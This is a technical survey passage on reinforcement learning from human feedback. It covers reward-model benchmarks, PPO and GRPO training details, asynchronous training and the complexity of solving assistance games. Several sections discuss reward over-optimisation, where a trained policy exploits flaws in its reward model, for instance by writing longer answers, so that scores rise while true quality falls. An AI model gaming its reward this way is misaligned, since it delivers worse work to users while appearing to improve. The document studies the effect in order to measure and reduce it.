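The first widely used benchmark for reward models was *RewardBench* (2024), which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Within months, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

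Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built the successor partly to fix this. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and previously unpublished. In five of its six subject areas, the reward model must find the single correct reply among four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They also tested 113 reward models on best-of-16 sampling across tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, using replies from a single policy. Benchmark score and task performance had a correlation of 0.87, strong enough to make the benchmark useful for choosing a model to rank replies.

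They then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy, an early version of the open model Tulu 3, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Weak reward models gave weak results, but all those with benchmark scores between about 50 and 68 produced policies with similar averages, close to the 60.3 that Tulu reached with direct preference optimisation.

Policies trained with some of the best-scoring reward models often failed to improve. These reward models had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, whereas the policy came from Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model. A second setting of the KL penalty (which penalises moving away from the starting policy) did not help. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues therefore advise developers to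 apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished model. The models here shared a base model and a tokeniser (the component that splits text into units), so a reward model from an unrelated family might do even worse.

The evidence on unrelated families is less discouraging. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used seven reward models to train the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives its results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure the quality of general answers, and on FoFo, which measures whether the model follows formatting instructions. The two POLAR reward models are the paper's own.

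| Reward model used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | FoFo |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 23.7 | 42.3 | 37.0 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 48.6 | 45.3 | 30.6 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 51.7 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 50.0 | 39.8 | 32.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 50.6 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| WorldPM-72B | 41.2 | 38.8 | 37.4 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 50.2 | 52.6 | 38.3 |
| POLAR-7B | 72.3 | 62.0 | 45.7 |

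All seven reward models raised the AlpacaEval score, including the InternLM2 models, which come from a different family than the policy. But four lowered the Arena-Hard score, and four lowered the FoFo score. Skywork-Reward-8B is built on Llama 3.1, like the policy, yet it did worse on Arena-Hard than the smaller InternLM2 model. A reward model can therefore work with a policy from another family, but a developer who checks only one test may miss lower scores on others.

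Later comparisons had similar results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of several sizes and found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily give a better result. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths were much more stable, and accuracy on a mathematics test was about 3 per cent higher.

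*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement before choosing a reply. They had similar benchmark scores, and each was used to train the same Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests while the other collapsed.

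*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models predict particular people's preferences, compared three benchmarks with the results of PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two benchmarks and 0.37 for its own. All three are rounded multiples of 1/35, as expected if only six reward models were ranked, so they are probably very noisy.

### When the score rises and quality falls

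Best-of-n sampling chooses among replies from the original policy. PPO changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score replies unlike those in its training data. PPO also moves the policy towards replies that score well, including those the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect. Human labelling would have required an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest. They then optimised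 policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This quantity is zero when the two give every reply the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. For best-of-n sampling it is usually calculated as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 samples. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

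$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss, with separate values for each method. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance. To take invented values, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best result comes at a divergence of 4, or roughly 150 samples, and drawing more makes the chosen reply worse on average. The second curve has the same rise and fall but bends more slowly. Gao and colleagues devised the first formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples and then tested it at 60,000, where its prediction held.

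Two mechanisms probably contribute. The simpler one is noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking high-scoring replies then selects for luck as much as for quality, and only half of the apparent gain is real. True quality still rises, however, so noise of this kind cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls. The second mechanism, which can explain the fall, is that the link between the proxy and the truth weakens as the policy changes. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers until the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this second mechanism.

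Larger reward models withstood more optimization, and β fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but going through the same data four times did not. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

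In these experiments, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If people's choices differ from what they want, that adds another error that Gao and colleagues did not measure. The gold and proxy models also had the same architecture, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods' results well too. Over-optimisation seems to come from training a policy hard on limited preference data. An assistance policy that optimises against a flawed model of the human might have a similar problem.

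### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The argument treats training as a search for the best of many replies whose true qualities follow a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, and they give no information about any others. The best of 2M randomly drawn replies is at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average, so no fitting method can gain more than that. A separate argument limits the gain from a divergence of K to $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The lower of the two limits applies.

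The permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the dataset justifies only about 0.7 more. Divergence beyond that brings no gain in the theory and risks over-optimisation in practice.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold score followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so this test does not settle the exact form, though the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M fitted far worse, at 0.571. The trend held when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels. They only selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy,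 rather than training one, and used no human labels.

### Remedies, and what they do to the separation

The cheapest remedies keep reward modelling and policy training separate. A laboratory can fit a larger reward model, as the Nemotron-Cascade result suggests, or collect more comparisons at the start, with the diminishing returns just described. It can also stop policy training early. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The reward score keeps rising, so the laboratory cannot use it to decide when to stop and needs an outside check on quality, such as a fresh round of human evaluation.

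Another remedy is to use an ensemble of reward models. Christiano and colleagues fitted three, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them. A reply that exploits a quirk in one model then gains less if the others do not share the quirk. A more cautious scorer can also give lower scores to replies when its estimates are uncertain. Aouad and colleagues list both approaches among the methods that can reduce over-optimisation. Neither requires labellers to see the new policy, so the stages remain separate and most of the extra work is computation. However, all the models learn from the same labels. If no labeller saw a certain kind of reply, every model has to extrapolate, and their scores may agree even when they are wrong.

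Matching a reward model to a policy makes it harder to reuse with other policies. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. *Llama 2* argues that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour made-up answers. Anyone who follows the advice in *RewardBench 2* also has to refit the reward model when they switch to a new line of models. The old comparisons may still be usable, in which case refitting takes computation but no new human work.

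Fresh labels tie the stages together most tightly, because people have to judge outputs from the current policy before training can continue. Gao and colleagues estimated what this could gain. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by

$$\beta\,d\log k$$

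than it would be after a single round. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about $0.7\beta d$, so the first few rounds are the most valuable. The estimate rests on assumptions they did not test, and new rounds do nothing about the loss from simple noise. It does fit Meta's suspicion that updating its models between rounds had kept its two reward models from drifting apart. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived does not directly apply here either, because it assumes that someone chose the pairs without any knowledge of which replies were good.

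Even this remedy falls well short of a joint policy, since the labeller still only judges finished outputs.

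## Training the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm

Once a laboratory has frozen its reward model, it can train the policy without further human answers. The program draws a prompt from a stored list, the policy writes a response, and the reward model returns a score. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers had studied problems of this form long before chat assistants existed, so laboratories could start from a published algorithm. Running it on a large language model took a lot of engineering, but none of it required a model of the person the assistant would serve.

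### One choice or a sequence of choices

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, a paper on open-source training software, describe the task as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, the learner makes one choice, receives a reward and starts afresh. Here the choice is a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the reward is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

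The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, which compares the policy $\pi$ with the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. β sets the penalty's weight. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two policies.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the task also fits the definition of a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with that token added. Each token's reward includes its share of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so without discounting the token rewards add up to $R(x,y)$ and both formulations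 have the same objective. The token version is easier to learn from because an algorithm that can credit individual tokens doesn't have to treat each text as a separate option. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{249}$ possible texts of 53 tokens.

Unlike the robot in the kitchen, a language model here sees the complete state, and the next state depends only on its own action. The prompt may leave the user's goal unclear, but the reward model gives each reply a single fixed score, so the policy has no hidden θ to infer and no second agent to anticipate. The training program can therefore easily run thousands of episodes in parallel, repeat a prompt as often as needed and restart after a crash. But each episode ends before anyone could answer a clarifying question, so the policy benefits from asking one only if the reward model scores the question itself highly.

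### What the penalty costs

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, using open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a penalty coefficient β of 0.05. In one logged example, the reward model gave a finished summary a score of 4.50. If that summary had 30 tokens and the trained policy gave each of them twice the probability that the reference policy did, the penalty per token would be 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The total penalty would be 1.04, leaving a penalised reward of 3.46. A token that training has made less likely gets a small bonus instead, but the average penalty over the policy's own samples is never negative.

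One can also work out where training would end if it reached the exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, at the optimum. A penalty of this size is therefore a weak restraint by itself, and much depends on stopping training well before the optimum. Two of the runs with the 1-billion-parameter model were clearly over-optimised. They reached divergences of about 50 and 85, for which the penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points, and they still had higher penalised rewards than the other runs. Yet their summaries beat human-written ones in less than 20 per cent of the comparisons judged by GPT-3.5.

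### One update with PPO

With Huang and colleagues' settings, each update starts with 512 prompts. The policy generates a summary for each prompt, and the program records the probability the policy assigned to every token. The reward model scores the finished summaries, and the reference policy supplies the probabilities needed for the penalty. A fourth network, called the value network or critic, predicts from each partial summary how much reward is still to come.

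The program then estimates each token's advantage, meaning how much better things went after that token than the critic expected. It starts from the critic's errors. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V(s_t)$ the prediction just before that token, then

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Huang and colleagues did not discount later reward (γ = 1) and set λ to 0.95. For example, if the critic predicted 4.0, 4.2 and 4.1 before each of the last three tokens of a summary, and the final score was 4.50, then ignoring the penalty, the errors are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the advantages are about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.40. The middle token lowered the critic's prediction but still gets a positive advantage, because the final score was higher than the critic had predicted. A smaller λ would give that token less credit for the final score.

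Next comes the change to the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the program sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between its two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token sampled at a probability of 10 per cent with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen to 12 per cent. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to lower its probability stops at 8 per cent. When the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum leaves the full correction in force.

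This limit lets the program train on each batch four times without changing the policy too much based on old samples. The critic learns from the same batch by reducing the squared error of its predictions. The program then discards the summaries and samples new ones. A full run used a million summaries, or nearly 2,000 batches and about 7,800 updates.

The clip limits how far the policy moves from its own version of a few minutes ago, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty limits that total change by comparing the policy with the model at the start of training.

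### From robots and Atari to text

The 2017 experiments used two older algorithms. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which pairs a policy with a critic as PPO does, and their simulated robots with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which keeps each new policy within a set distance of the last. They reused settings that had worked on ordinary tasks and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices, because a policy may explore too little when its reward function is changing. In Atari, they scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that the usual settings would still work.

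The results suggest that a learned reward can replace a programmed one. With 700 human comparisons, training nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, although it was less stable. Results on Atari games were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the learned reward worked better than the true score because labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, whereas random play rarely passes one. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level, possibly because the short clips confused the labellers. The reward model also kept changing during training, which made learning harder than it would be with a fixed one.

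PPO appeared in 2017. John Schulman, who had led the work on TRPO, and his colleagues at OpenAI replaced TRPO's explicit constraint on policy updates with a simpler clipped objective. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI used it again for its 2020 summarisation work and for InstructGPT, and Meta used it for Llama 2. The models, data and labelling instructions differed greatly between these projects, but the basic update stayed the same.

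### How far PPO was off the shelf

The algorithm was ready to use, but developers still needed a working implementation for language models. Huang and colleagues observe that open-source developers had found OpenAI's results hard to reproduce, and they list 25 details that matter. Many of these concern text handling more than reinforcement learning. For example, the reward model's score is meaningful only at the marker that ends a text, so a summary without the marker has no valid score and the program gives it −1. Developers often use the same marker to pad short texts to a standard length, but a model trained that way may never learn to stop. They also have to disable dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it makes the probability ratios in PPO wrong before the policy has changed.

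With these details in place, training was more reliable than its reputation suggests. Stiennon and colleagues had searched for good settings separately at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for supervised training, the reward model and PPO at all three model sizes, with four random seeds each. Huang and colleagues' judge preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The main failures were the two over-optimised runs.

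Hu and colleagues' own list of stabilising tricks includes a lower learning rate for the policy than for the critic. In their test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic's rate was 18 times higher. Huang and colleagues trained successfully with equal rates, so at least some tricks on such lists are probably optional. Both teams start the critic from the reward model's weights, which gives the policy sensible feedback from the first update.

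Hardware is the larger expense. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists what each network must keep in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run it. The last column below gives a rough calculation of the memory needed for networks of 70 billion parameters, using the paper's number formats. Each parameter takes two bytes. A network in training also needs at least four bytes per parameter for the gradient and eight for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters.

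| Network | Job during training | Held in memory | Size at 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy (actor) | writes responses and learns | weights, gradients, Adam's averages | 980 GB |
| value network (critic) | predicts reward and learns | weights, gradients, Adam's averages | 980 GB |
| reference policy | supplies probabilities for the penalty | weights | 140 GB |
| reward model | scores responses | weights | 140 GB |

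The total of 2,240 GB would fill 28 GPUs of 80 GB each, leaving no room for the text. Supervised training of the policy alone would need less than half as much memory.

Generating responses is the slowest part of each training cycle. When Hu and colleagues first profiled a 7-billion-parameter model, generation took about 80 per cent of the cycle. With their faster software and a 70-billion-parameter model, it took 50 per cent, while updating the networks took 40 per cent and scoring the responses, including the reference policy's computations, took about 7 per cent. A full cycle for 1,024 prompts took 75 minutes on 32 GPUs, compared with 173 minutes for an existing system that they had tuned as well as they could.

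The policy's weights also have to move from the software that trains it to the software that generates text. For a model of 70 billion parameters, this means transferring 140 GB per cycle, which can take over a third of the cycle if the two run on different machines. Sheng and colleagues arranged the networks and transfers more efficiently and report 1.53 to 20.57 times the throughput of other systems. The highest figure comes from a comparison with software that did not cache earlier computations during generation. For PPO, throughput averaged 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF. The developers ran these benchmarks themselves and forced all responses to the same length. The gains came from organising the computation better, without changing the learning problem. The code is public, so other teams can use it instead of repeating the engineering.

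### Changing the optimiser without new labels

PPO needs only prompts and a function that scores responses. The laboratory can therefore replace it with any other algorithm that works with these two inputs, and keep the same comparisons and fitted reward model. The best-known replacement is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

GRPO removes the critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score relative to the group:

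$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\delta}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If all four score the same, the advantages are zero and the group's scores do not change the policy. GRPO uses the same clipped objective as PPO. The usual version also keeps a KL penalty but, as *OpenSearch-VL* (2026) explains, adds it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

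In the table above, removing the critic saves 980 of 2,240 GB of memory, or 44 per cent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the saving at close to half of a run's memory. However, the feedback is coarser without a critic because every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a good answer contains one bad sentence, training reinforces that sentence too. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes crediting particular tokens this way as extremely difficult. A critic can in principle distinguish between tokens if its predictions are accurate.

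Developers have tried many other variations, including ReMax, which also drops the critic and generates an extra response as the point of comparison. *APPO* (2026) describes recent algorithms including REINFORCE++, which has no critic but keeps PPO's token-level penalties and normalised rewards, and MiniMax's CISPO, which changes what the algorithm clips. None of these changes affects what a labeller does, and the old labels can still go out of date, as they can with PPO.

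The interface also lets a laboratory replace the scorer. Sheng and colleagues point out that, for code and mathematics, a program that runs tests or checks the answer can replace the reward model without changing the surrounding training software. An AI model can also supply the comparisons instead of people.

Some methods combine reward modelling and policy training in one stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy so that β times the log ratio of policy to reference serves as the reward, up to a term that cancels when both replies answer the same prompt. The policy can then learn directly from the stored comparisons. In a small test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model to its supervised starting point 63.5 per cent of the time and the DPO model 60.1 per cent of the time. The standard errors were 3.8 points, so the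 test could not show which method was better. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out human choices less well than an ordinary reward model at all three model sizes.

*DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of personal notes on DeepSeek's latest models, describes another merger, in which one model learns both to write answers and to judge them, using little human annotation. This combines two networks in the pipeline, but the model still has no particular person's goal to infer.

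### Asynchronous training and the return of the critic

In standard, synchronous training, the policy finishes a whole batch of responses before it is updated. When some responses are far longer than others, most GPUs sit idle while the longest ones finish. Asynchronous systems let generation continue while other GPUs update the policy. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, report training up to 2.77 times as fast as synchronous systems on the same number of GPUs. In *MOLT* (2026), 12,000 updates to a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 68.55 hours asynchronously and 164.77 hours synchronously. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was almost the same, at 48.80 and 48.91 per cent.

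The drawback of asynchronous training is that the policy learns from responses written by an older version of itself. According to *ReFlow* (2026), limiting this staleness too tightly leaves GPUs idle, while allowing too much makes training unstable. *GAC* (2026) systematically compares synchronous and asynchronous training and finds that asynchronous training is substantially more likely to collapse. The encouraging MOLT result may therefore not hold for longer delays or bigger models.

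One difficulty with PPO is that its ratio requires the probability of each token under the policy that generated it. In an asynchronous system, a single response can span several versions of the policy, and keeping all of them is impractical. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use the probabilities recorded during generation and leave out any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range. In their tests, standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, while GRPO with this change trained stably.

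GRPO has a further problem here, because it cannot use a group of responses until the slowest one is finished. Hou and colleagues therefore sample one response per prompt. They need another baseline, so they bring back the critic, update it twice for every policy update and freeze part of it to keep it steady. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the model trained with their method solved 29.8 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent with the stabilised GRPO and 23.0 per cent before training. The difference between the two methods is about 14 problems out of 500. On the mathematics test BeyondAIME, their model scored 74.8 per cent against 70.8. The gains are modest and come from one starting model, but training was stable for about a thousand steps, which it was not with standard GRPO.

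### Large-scale training in 2026

GRPO is now the common default for training models to reason. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, treats it as the de facto choice. DeepSeek used it for its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The company first trained separate specialists with supervised learning and GRPO, then combined them through distillation, in which a single student model learns from the specialists.

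Other developers have gone back to using a critic. The Chinese company Z.ai used the method of Hou and colleagues to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Z.ai also used the method for its successor, GLM-5.3, and increased the throughput of its reinforcement learning by more than 2.3 times. *DORA* (2026) describes an asynchronous system that trained a model of about 500 billion parameters on thousands of processors. In tests, the system's end-to-end throughput was up to 2.12 times that of synchronous training.

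These examples all come from Chinese developers, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use. Much of the supporting research also concerns mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, so it is less informative about training on human preferences. The tasks have become more interactive. In the programming tests by Hou and colleagues, a model could take up to 300 turns on one problem. But the model was interacting with software, which has no hidden goal and which the laboratory can restart at any time.

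## What the exact solution of an assistance game requires

In an assistance game, the assistant must plan without seeing the person's goal, and the person's behaviour may depend on the assistant's plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 how to turn this two-player problem into a POMDP for a single planner. Existing algorithms could then in principle find the optimal pair of policies, but in practice they worked only when there were few possible goals. A faster method from 2018 removed part of the difficulty, but later theorems make it unlikely that any method can remove all of it.

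### One planner for both players

Planning for two players with different information is hard because each has to allow for whatever the other may have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem with an imaginary coordinator, an idea from control theory. The coordinator knows only what both players know, and gives each an instruction before every move. The robot has no private information, so its instruction is an action. Only the human knows θ, so her instruction has to be a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".

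The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state combines the state of the kitchen with θ, an action combines a rule for the human with an action for the robot, and the observation is the human's next move. Since the coordinator chose the rule, it can interpret the move. Preparing bread means that she wants a sandwich under the rule above, but it carries no information under the rule "prepare bread in either case". The coordinator can therefore weigh how much the robot would learn from a rule against how much the rule would slow down the cooking.

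In an assistance game, θ is the only private information and it never changes, so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. In a general two-player problem, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations so far, and would grow with every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in an assistance game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same expected return.

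The drawback is a very long list of actions. If the human has $|A^H|$ actions and there are $|\Theta|$ possible goals, the planner can choose among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\times|A^R|$$

combinations of a rule and a robot action. Suppose the kitchen stocks only two ingredients, so each player has three options, counting "nothing". Two recipes then allow 3² = 9 rules for the human and 9 × 3 = 27 actions for the planner. Three recipes give 81 actions, and six give 2,187.

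The number of plans grows even faster. Value iteration, the standard exact method for POMDPs, starts at the last step and works backwards, building longer plans out of shorter ones. A two-step plan needs one action now and another for each of the three moves the human might make next. With two recipes there are 27 actions, so there are up to 27⁴ = 531,441 such plans. With three recipes there are up to 43 million, and with four up to 3.5 billion, although the method can discard any plan that is not the best for some belief.

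### Taking the human's rules out of the search

Malik and colleagues found in 2018 that the planner can work out the human's best move for each recipe separately, without searching through the human's rules. This is possible because the robot's response to each human move, and the value of every follow-up plan under each recipe, are already known when value iteration evaluates a plan.

In the two-step kitchen with all three ingredients, any surplus unit spoils the meal. Under the plan described earlier, the robot prepares meat and then follows the human's lead. If she wants soup, she succeeds by starting with tomatoes and fails by starting with bread or meat. If she wants a sandwich, starting with bread works. Because the plan already fixes the robot's responses, we can work out how she should make a sandwich without considering what she would do if she wanted soup.

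In symbols, let $b(\theta)$ be the robot's belief and $Q_\theta(a)$ the value of human action $a$ to a person who wants θ, given the robot's plan. Then

$$\max_{\delta}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,Q_\theta(\delta(\theta))=\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a}Q_\theta(a)$$

where δ ranges over all the human's rules. With six recipes and three actions, the left side compares 729 rules, but the right side needs only 18 values. Malik and colleagues build this maximum into the Bellman update, the step in which value iteration computes the value of a plan from the values of its continuations:

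$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Here $s$ includes θ, σ is the robot's plan, $a^R$ is its first action and $v(a^H)$ is its follow-up to human action $a^H$. The planner now chooses only among the robot's own actions, which removes the factor $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, and the result is still exactly optimal. If the human makes mistakes, the planner averages over her likely actions instead of taking the maximum, with the same amount of computation.

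The table gives the planner's action count under the original reduction and the time each method took to solve the kitchen with two ingredients.

| Recipes | Planner's actions in the original reduction | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory (16 GB) | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
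| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,550 times as fast. The number of possible plans fits the failures well. Going from two recipes to three multiplies the number of possible two-step plans by 81, and the standard method took 89 times as long. With four recipes, storing one eight-byte number for each of the 3.5 billion plans would take 28 GB.

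### What the faster method leaves

Extra recipes add little computation to the modified update, but extra ingredients and extra steps still add a lot. It took a fraction of a second with two ingredients and five seconds with three. The standard method hit a two-hour time limit with three ingredients.

Longer games are harder to solve exactly because the robot has many more possible plans. If the human and the robot each have three actions, the robot has at most 3 × 3³ = 81 two-step plans, however many recipes there are. It has about 1.6 million three-step plans and more than 10¹⁹ four-step plans. Discarding inferior plans helps, but Malik and colleagues could still solve the longer games only approximately, so they kept every game in a small study with human participants to two steps, although they had wanted to vary the length.

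They also added their update to two approximate methods. One evaluates plans at a sample of beliefs instead of all beliefs. Given an hour, the standard version found nothing of value with five ingredients, while the modified version reached the best possible result with up to seven. The other, POMCP, estimates values from random simulations. With four recipes and four ingredients, it averaged 0.63 with the update and 0.43 without, though individual runs varied a lot.

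One of the solved games had about 10¹⁰ states, so a large number of states is not an obstacle in itself. The number of branches matters more. In a second task, a human and a rover took turns collecting rocks on a five-by-five grid. When each could make two moves per turn, the modified POMCP needed up to two hours of computation, and the standard version ran out of memory almost immediately.

An assistance game can also have more than one exact solution. In the optimal pair that Malik and colleagues describe for sandwich and soup, the human prepares tomatoes first if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting makes no progress on the meal, so it is only a signal. Starting with bread, as in the example above, also gets the sandwich made in two steps. Nothing in the algorithm favours either convention, and a real cook would have to know which one the robot was using. Hadfield-Menell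 and colleagues accept that designers cannot program both players, but suggest that optimal pairs might at least help train people to be better teachers.

### How hard the hardest cases are

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem's description. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and NEXP contains those for which even checking a solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in it. NEXP-complete problems have been proved to have no polynomial-time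 algorithm. Most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

| Problem | Who lacks what information | Exact solution in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | nobody lacks any | P-complete |
| POMDP | the only agent cannot see part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| helping a person with a known policy and a hidden goal | the assistant cannot see the goal | PSPACE-complete |
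| decentralised POMDP | two or more agents each see different things | NEXP-complete |

These results assume that the number of steps is no larger than roughly the size of the problem's description.

The last row comes from *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), first presented in 2000. Its proof encodes a tiling puzzle as a short game. For example, the puzzle might be to tile a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Over 40 steps, the environment picks two squares at random, one binary digit at a time, and shows one to each player. Each player then names a tile without knowing which square the other saw, and they lose a point if the two tiles break a rule. They can be sure of losing nothing only if both follow the same valid plan for the whole floor. A game of about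 40 steps can therefore be as hard as tiling a floor of about a million squares. An exact algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

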